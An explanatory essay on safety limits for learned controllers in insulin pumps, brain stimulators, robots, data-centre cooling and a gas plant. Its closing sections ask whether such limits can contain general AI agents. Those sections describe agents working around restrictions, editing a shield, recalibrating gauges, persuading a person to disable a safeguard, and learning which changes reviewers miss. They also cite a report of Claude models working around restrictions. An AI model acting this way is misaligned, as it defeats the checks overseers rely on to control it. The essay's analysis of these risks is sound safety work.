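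A controller that learns by trial and error could give a patient a dangerous dose of insulin while learning, so developers train it on simulated patients. The controller with individual discount factors kept simulated glucose in range 89.6% of the time with unannounced meals. In another system, reinforcement learning chose only the size of the bolus after a separate algorithm had detected a meal. Time in range was 71.2%, compared with 76.2% for a simulated hybrid system whose users misjudged their carbohydrate. These figures depend heavily on how realistic the simulator is. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a meal-detection algorithm that produced quite different time in range on two standard simulators.

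Some designs restrict the learning itself. de Farias and Bessa (2022), in *Intelligent Control with Artificial Neural Networks for Automated Insulin Delivery Systems*, propose a controller whose neural network keeps adapting to the patient without meal announcements. To guard against overdoses, they keep the network's weights within set bounds. This limits how far the controller's behavior can drift. A cap on the dose is easier to check, though, because a clinician can judge whether five units of insulin is too much but not whether a network weight is too large.

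Reinforcement learning has been tested in people with diabetes under closer supervision. In a Chinese trial published in 2023, a reinforcement learning system recommended insulin doses for 16 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. Their average glucose fell from about 200 to 155 mg/dL, but the trial had no comparison group. The hospital setting provided the safeguards, since the software did not control a pump and staff were there to treat low blood glucose.

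### Learned control of brain stimulation

The adaptive stimulators on the market do not learn from data. The forecasting model by Falciglia and colleagues would only help a neurologist update the thresholds, within the existing limits on stimulation current.

In 2023, engineers at Duke University reported training a reinforcement-learning controller on patients' past recordings and then using it to adjust stimulation in four people with Parkinson's during clinic visits. It controlled symptoms about as well as constant stimulation did, and the device used less energy. Training on past recordings avoids experimenting on the patient, but the controller can learn little about currents that the recordings do not include. Because the tests took place in the clinic, staff could step in if symptoms worsened.

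Learning is in one respect safer in adaptive brain stimulation than in insulin delivery. If a clinician has already tested the lowest and highest currents, a controller that tries currents between them will usually cause no more than brief discomfort or a brief return of symptoms.

Choosing the reward is harder. Stimulation usually weakens the beta rhythm, so software rewarded only for low beta would tend to keep the current at the upper limit all day. Designers can penalize higher current, but then they must decide how much stiffness to accept in exchange for less current. Because beta is an imperfect measure of symptoms, a controller could also improve its score while the patient felt worse, and the limits on current would not reveal this.

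### Changing an algorithm after approval

A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This is awkward for learned software, which developers may want to retrain whenever they have more data. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve planned changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan like the one Medtronic has for the 780G.

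Under the FDA's guidance for AI-enabled devices, the company should use such a plan to describe the specific changes it intends to make, explain how it will develop, test and release each one, and assess the benefits and risks, including how several changes might interact. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. After that, the company can make the listed changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan. Any other significant change needs the usual review.

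For example, a plan might let a company retrain a meal detector on new data, as long as the new version detects at least as many meals as the old one and reports no more than one false meal a week. Raising the maximum automatic dose from three units to four would fall outside that plan, even if the company thought the better detector justified it.

Plans can cover either an update that goes to every user or software that adapts to each patient. Sending everyone the same update is easier to control, because the company can test the exact version that people will receive. If the software keeps learning on the patient's own pump, nobody can test every version in advance, so the company has to show that the device remains safe across the range that learning can reach. This is much easier if a fixed dose limit defines that range.

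The tests in the plan also need to cover more than average results. A retrained network could raise time in range for most users but still give too much insulin after one uncommon kind of sensor fault. Running the old and retrained networks on the same stored cases, including past faults and severe lows, would catch some of these errors before release.

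## Do the conditions that make these limits work hold for other AI systems?

If a fixed dose limit holds whatever an insulin algorithm calculates, a company can retrain the algorithm without making the whole case for its safety again. The same reasoning could apply to AI that runs other equipment, because engineers need less trust in a controller if something simpler limits what it can do. For insulin pumps and brain stimulators, the argument rests on six conditions:

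1. The controller's output is one quantity, and engineers know the worst it can do.
2. Harm develops slowly enough to correct.
3. A remedy is at hand.
4. The fallback is itself a treatment.
5. Something outside the controller enforces the limit.
6. The controller cannot change the limit and does not try to.

An AI system that met all six conditions could reasonably act without approval for each action, but even the medical devices only partly meet some of them.

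| Condition | Insulin delivery | Adaptive brain stimulation |
|---|---|---|
| One output, known worst case | Known for an hour at the maximum rate, less so for a whole night | Known, if the clinician has tested both current limits |
| Slow harm | Usually hours | Most effects wear off quickly, but a fall is immediate |
| Remedy | Sugar, if the user is awake; injected insulin | The patient's handset |
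| Fallback that treats | Basal insulin, unless the pump has failed | A fixed current |
| Limit outside the controller | The pump's own maximum; many tighter limits are in the dosing software | The clinician sets the limits, and the stimulator applies them |
| Controller leaves the limit alone | Mostly, though some algorithms influence their own maximum | Yes |

A device can fail one condition and still be reasonably safe if the others make up for it. A blocked pump has no fallback, but the user normally has hours to notice and inject insulin. The worst cases occur when two conditions fail together, as when a pump stops while its user is asleep.

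### A simple controller on standby

Engineers outside medicine have worked on the same problem for decades. In 2001 Lui Sha described the Simplex architecture, which combines a simple controller that engineers have verified with a high-performance controller that nobody can fully verify. Crenshaw (2008) summarizes it as a way to keep the safety of the first and gain the features of the second. A monitor lets the high-performance controller run until the system nears an unsafe state, then switches to the simple one. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) notes that engineers have to design the switching rule separately for each system.

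Run-time assurance is the broader term for checking a controller's commands during operation and replacing the unsafe ones. Some versions switch to a backup controller, as Simplex does. Others make the smallest change that keeps the command safe, which avoids abrupt takeovers but requires more computation.

The hard part of designing a safety monitor is deciding when it should step in. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes allowed states from safe ones. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour is in an allowed state because it has not hit anything, but it is not safe because braking can no longer prevent the crash. The monitor has to act while the car can still stop, so its designers must know how well the brakes work. The same difficulty arises in insulin delivery when glucose is normal but too much insulin is already active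 in the body.

One such system saved a student pilot who passed out in a hard turn while flying an F-16 over Arizona in May 2016. The jet dived from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. The instructor radioed three times. At about the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

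In this case, the controller that needed a backup was a person. The rescue also shows that even fast-developing harm can be prevented if the correction is faster. A jet responds to its controls almost at once, so a few seconds were enough. An insulin pump has hours to respond, but it cannot remove insulin it has already delivered.

A backup that steps in too often can lose its users' trust. The F-16 system's designers ranked "do no harm" first among its requirements, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions" third. They also let pilots turn the system off, and Hobbs and colleagues report that one pilot thought a single false activation would probably lead pilots to do so. The designers therefore aimed for the system to act only when pilots had less than 1.5 seconds left to avoid the ground. The MiniMed 670G lost a third of its users partly because its safeguards required attention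 much earlier and more often.

The backup also needs a safe state to switch to. For a car, this can be a stop. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, so engineers may instead program it to fly in a safe circle. For an insulin pump that has lost its sensor, the safe state is delivering basal insulin.

A second copy of the main controller would make a poor backup because both copies could make the same mistake. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) explains that learned components are especially prone to these shared faults and that engineers therefore use a different kind of algorithm or sensor as the backup.

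This approach has worked with learned controllers in robots. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) applied Simplex to path-following mobile robots whose main controller had learned by imitating examples. The system remained safe when the researchers introduced faults. The learned controller could act more freely when engineers had certified that the backup could recover from a wider range of states. If that range is too small, the backup takes over when there is no danger.

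### Shielding a learner

Shielding applies the same idea to reinforcement learning. A shield blocks any action that could later make a violation of a safety rule unavoidable. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, illustrate this with a hot water tank. The software controls the inflow valve and tries to learn how to use the least energy for heating. The engineers know the following:

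- The tank holds 100 liters and must never overflow or run dry.
- When the valve is open, 1 to 2 liters flow in each second.
- Between 0 and 1 liter flows out each second.
- To limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change.

The shield is based on the worst case the model allows. If the valve opens and nothing flows out, the tank gains up to 2 × 3 = 6 liters before the valve can close. The shield therefore lets the valve open at 93 liters, where the level could reach 99, but not at 94, where it could reach 100. If the valve closes at 4 liters, up to 3 could drain before it can reopen, leaving 1, so the shield keeps the valve open when the level is below 4 liters.

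The software can try anything within these limits, and the shield works regardless of how the software learns. But the guarantee holds only while the model matches the equipment. The table shows what happens if someone later installs a stronger pump that delivers 3 liters a second without updating the shield.

| Level when the software tries to open the valve | Shield's response | Highest level if the inflow is at most 2 liters a second | Highest level if it is really 3 |
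|---|---|---|---|
| 80 liters | Allows it | 86 | 89 |
| 93 liters | Allows it | 99 | 102 (overflow) |
| 94 liters | Blocks it | No inflow | No inflow |

A gauge that reads 5 liters too low would cause the same failure. When it read 93, the tank would hold 98 liters and could overflow within seconds. Shielding, like every insulin limit that relies on a sensor, can therefore fail when the sensor is wrong.

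The methods differ mainly in how much engineers have to know about the equipment.

| Method | What engineers must know |
|---|---|
| Hard limit on output | The largest output that is safe |
| Simplex | The current state, and the states from which the backup can recover |
| Run-time assurance that adjusts commands | The current state, and how each command would change it |
| Shielding | The current state, the safety rules in precise form, and everything that could happen after each action |

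A hard limit requires the least knowledge but gives the weakest guarantee. Capping the inflow at 2 liters a second would not stop the tank from overflowing, just as a maximum basal rate does not stop insulin from building up overnight. The cap on insulin on board that Bertachi and colleagues tested is closer to a shield, because it uses a model to estimate how much insulin is already in the body.

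Shields become harder to build as the equipment gets more complicated. To compute the shield for this tank, Alshiekh and colleagues had to consider 602 combinations of conditions, even though the tank has only one valve and they grouped the water levels coarsely. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a tool that automatically builds the model for small simulated worlds and computes the shield once, before training starts. In one of these worlds, the learner has to avoid an opponent. The shield was computed for the opponent's worst behavior, so the learner could be trained on its task without having to learn how to escape by trial and error.

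Designers can instead penalize unsafe actions through the reward, but this only discourages them. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) describes a cooling controller that first learned by imitation and then had its unsafe actions corrected before they took effect. It had far fewer temperature violations than a system that relied on rewards, and it still saved substantial power.

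However, a shielded learner may never learn to behave safely without the shield. If the shield replaces an unsafe action with a safe one and the learner receives the reward for the safe one, training does not discourage it from proposing the unsafe action again. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore keep the shield active after training. An operator who looked only at the controller's record of safe actions might wrongly conclude that it no longer needed the shield.

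### Cooling plants and a gas plant

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how Google gave AI direct control of cooling in several data centers in the late 2010s. Every five minutes, software in the cloud read thousands of sensors, predicted how different actions would affect energy use and temperature, and chose the best action that met its safety constraints. It ruled out any action in which it had low confidence.

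The data center's local control system then checked each command against its own constraints before carrying it out. If the AI violated a safety constraint, control switched automatically to a neutral state. Operators could also exit AI control at any time, which returned the plant to the rules it had used before.

This arrangement met most of the six conditions. The local system enforced limits that the cloud software did not control, and the fallback kept the servers cool. The AI had more than one output, and Gamble and Gao put the number of possible actions in the billions. But every action was a combination of settings on known equipment, so engineers could still set bounds on them.

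The limits involved a trade-off, as they do in insulin delivery. Google deliberately kept the AI within a narrow operating range and accepted smaller energy savings. Even so, Gamble and Gao report that the improvement in cooling efficiency grew from 12% at launch to about 30% after nine months. They compared the system with its own past performance rather than with a similar plant running at the same time, so weather or other changes could account for part of the gain. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that critics faulted an earlier Google claim of a 40% reduction for lacking peer review and reproducibility.

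The same paper cites a 2025 report of 14% to 21% energy savings from reinforcement learning in a working data center. That controller learned from stored records, which avoids risky experiments on live equipment. Google's system may not have used reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as a confirmed case, and Gamble and Gao's description sounds more like the model predictive control used in some insulin pumps.

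The survey does include two live experiments that researchers ran in commercial buildings with the building-management company Trane Technologies. Their controller chose 12 numerical settings and switched equipment on and off. Its designers could guarantee that the settings would stay within limits, but could only predict whether temperatures and other readings would. Designers of insulin systems can likewise guarantee a maximum dose, but can only predict whether glucose will stay above a minimum level.

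More recently, in October 2025, the Japanese automation company Yokogawa (2025) announced that several AI agents were controlling part of Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The agents run a unit that uses a liquid called amine to remove acidic gases from natural gas. According to Control Global's *Aramco and Yokogawa commission autonomous-control, AI agents*, they use reinforcement learning and trained on a simulator of the plant. Yokogawa evaluated them, then connected them to the plant's existing control system so that its safety functions would still apply.

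The companies introduced the agents in three phases. Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025) reports initial results of 10% to 15% less amine and steam, about 5% less electricity, and much less manual intervention by operators. These are the companies' own figures, and a detailed evaluation was still under way. The drop in manual intervention is ambiguous, because operators step in less both when a controller works well and when they pay less attention.

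The Fadhili design meets the condition that something outside the controller enforces the limits. The savings do not show how good those limits are, because a plant can run efficiently for months without reaching them. Better evidence would be how often the safety functions had to intervene and whether they did so in time.

Limits that work at installation can also fail later. Security agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), warn of two ways this can happen in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (December 2025), a guide to using AI in industrial control. A model of a process can drift away from reality, as in the example of the water tank with the stronger pump, or safety processes can be bypassed. A bypass is worse because even a perfect limit has no effect on a command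 that never passes through it.

### An agent with many ways to act

All of these controllers choose values from a list that engineers wrote in advance. A general-purpose agent, such as a language model that can write code and operate other software, has no such list. It might adjust a thermostat, edit the program that reads the thermostat, order a replacement part or email the building manager. Nobody can state the worst outcome of every sequence of such actions, so the condition that the worst case is known does not hold.

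The limits also work only if the controller doesn't bypass them, which is in doubt for other AI systems. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude models sometimes worked around restrictions, though the cases found so far had minimal real-world impact.

An insulin algorithm cannot work around a limit, because its only action is to set a dose. When a limit cuts one dose, the algorithm calculates another five minutes later. At worst, an effect such as windup makes it keep calculating doses that are too high, and the limit still applies to them. An agent that can look for other routes to its goal may try to get around the limit.

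Rules for what an agent may do are also harder to write. Engineers can state exactly when a tank overflows. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, point out that an instruction such as "maintain a safe distance" has no precise meaning until someone specifies the circumstances. They add that monitors cannot check every rule during operation, because some depend on future events or on conditions that no sensor measures.

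Stopping may not be a safe fallback for an agent either. If it stops halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new system, some records may be missing from both the old system and the new one. Engineers can prepare for this by keeping a backup copy, but they would need a different plan for each kind of task.

### Can a physical interlock contain a general agent?

A good reply to these worries is that some safety mechanisms work the same way whatever system they constrain. An interlock rules out a dangerous combination, such as an elevator moving while its doors are open, no matter who or what presses the buttons. Hobbs and colleagues say that a run-time assurance system can likewise have a guarantee that holds for any main controller. If a general agent controlled the water tank through the shielded valve, it could not make the tank overflow, even if it tried, as long as the shield's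 model and gauge were accurate.

The agent's motives would therefore not matter, as long as all its commands to the equipment passed through the shield. Zheng and colleagues recommend designing physical systems with large AI models on this principle. The model can be as capable as its builders want, but its authority to act depends on a monitor and a simpler, verified controller. This approach suits a general agent that can affect the physical world only through a few machines that engineers understand well, such as a laboratory heater with a separate thermal cutoff.

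The reply is weaker when an agent controls several things at once. Suppose someone adds a second, identical valve to the tank, with its own copy of the shield. At 93 liters, each shield calculates that its valve can add at most 6 liters and allows it to open. Together the valves could add 12 liters, bringing the level to 105. A single shield for both valves would prevent this, but its designers would have to know about every valve. The more equipment an agent can reach, the more such combinations they must consider.

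An interlock also fails if the agent can get around it or change what it relies on. A software shield does not protect against an agent that can edit the shield, recalibrate the gauge or send commands directly to the valve. The hard limits in AndroidAPS are similarly vulnerable if malware gets onto the phone. A mechanical float that closes the inlet when the tank is nearly full is safer, because no software command can alter it. But an agent could still give a person a convincing reason to disable the float.

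Harm can also occur within the limits. The shield ensures that the tank always holds some water, but not that the water is hot. Benjamin Stecher's stimulator could stay within its permitted range and still leave him undertreated for weeks. A general agent has many more ways to do a job badly without exceeding any limit that engineers thought to set.

Many actions by AI agents involve no physical quantity that can be limited. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) proposes checking AI agents' changes to cloud computing systems before they take effect. The check can reliably block any change that lacks the required approval, but there is still some chance that an approval is wrong.

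Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 changes a month, one in 1,000 of them is harmful, and reviewers catch 99% of the harmful ones. About one harmful change would get through every ten months. That may be acceptable for a website whose owners can undo the change within minutes. It would be much less acceptable for an insulin pump, where a single command could deliver a fatal dose if the pump had no maximum. The estimate assumes harmful changes are ordinary mistakes. If the agent learned which changes the reviewers tended to miss, the 99% figure would no longer apply.
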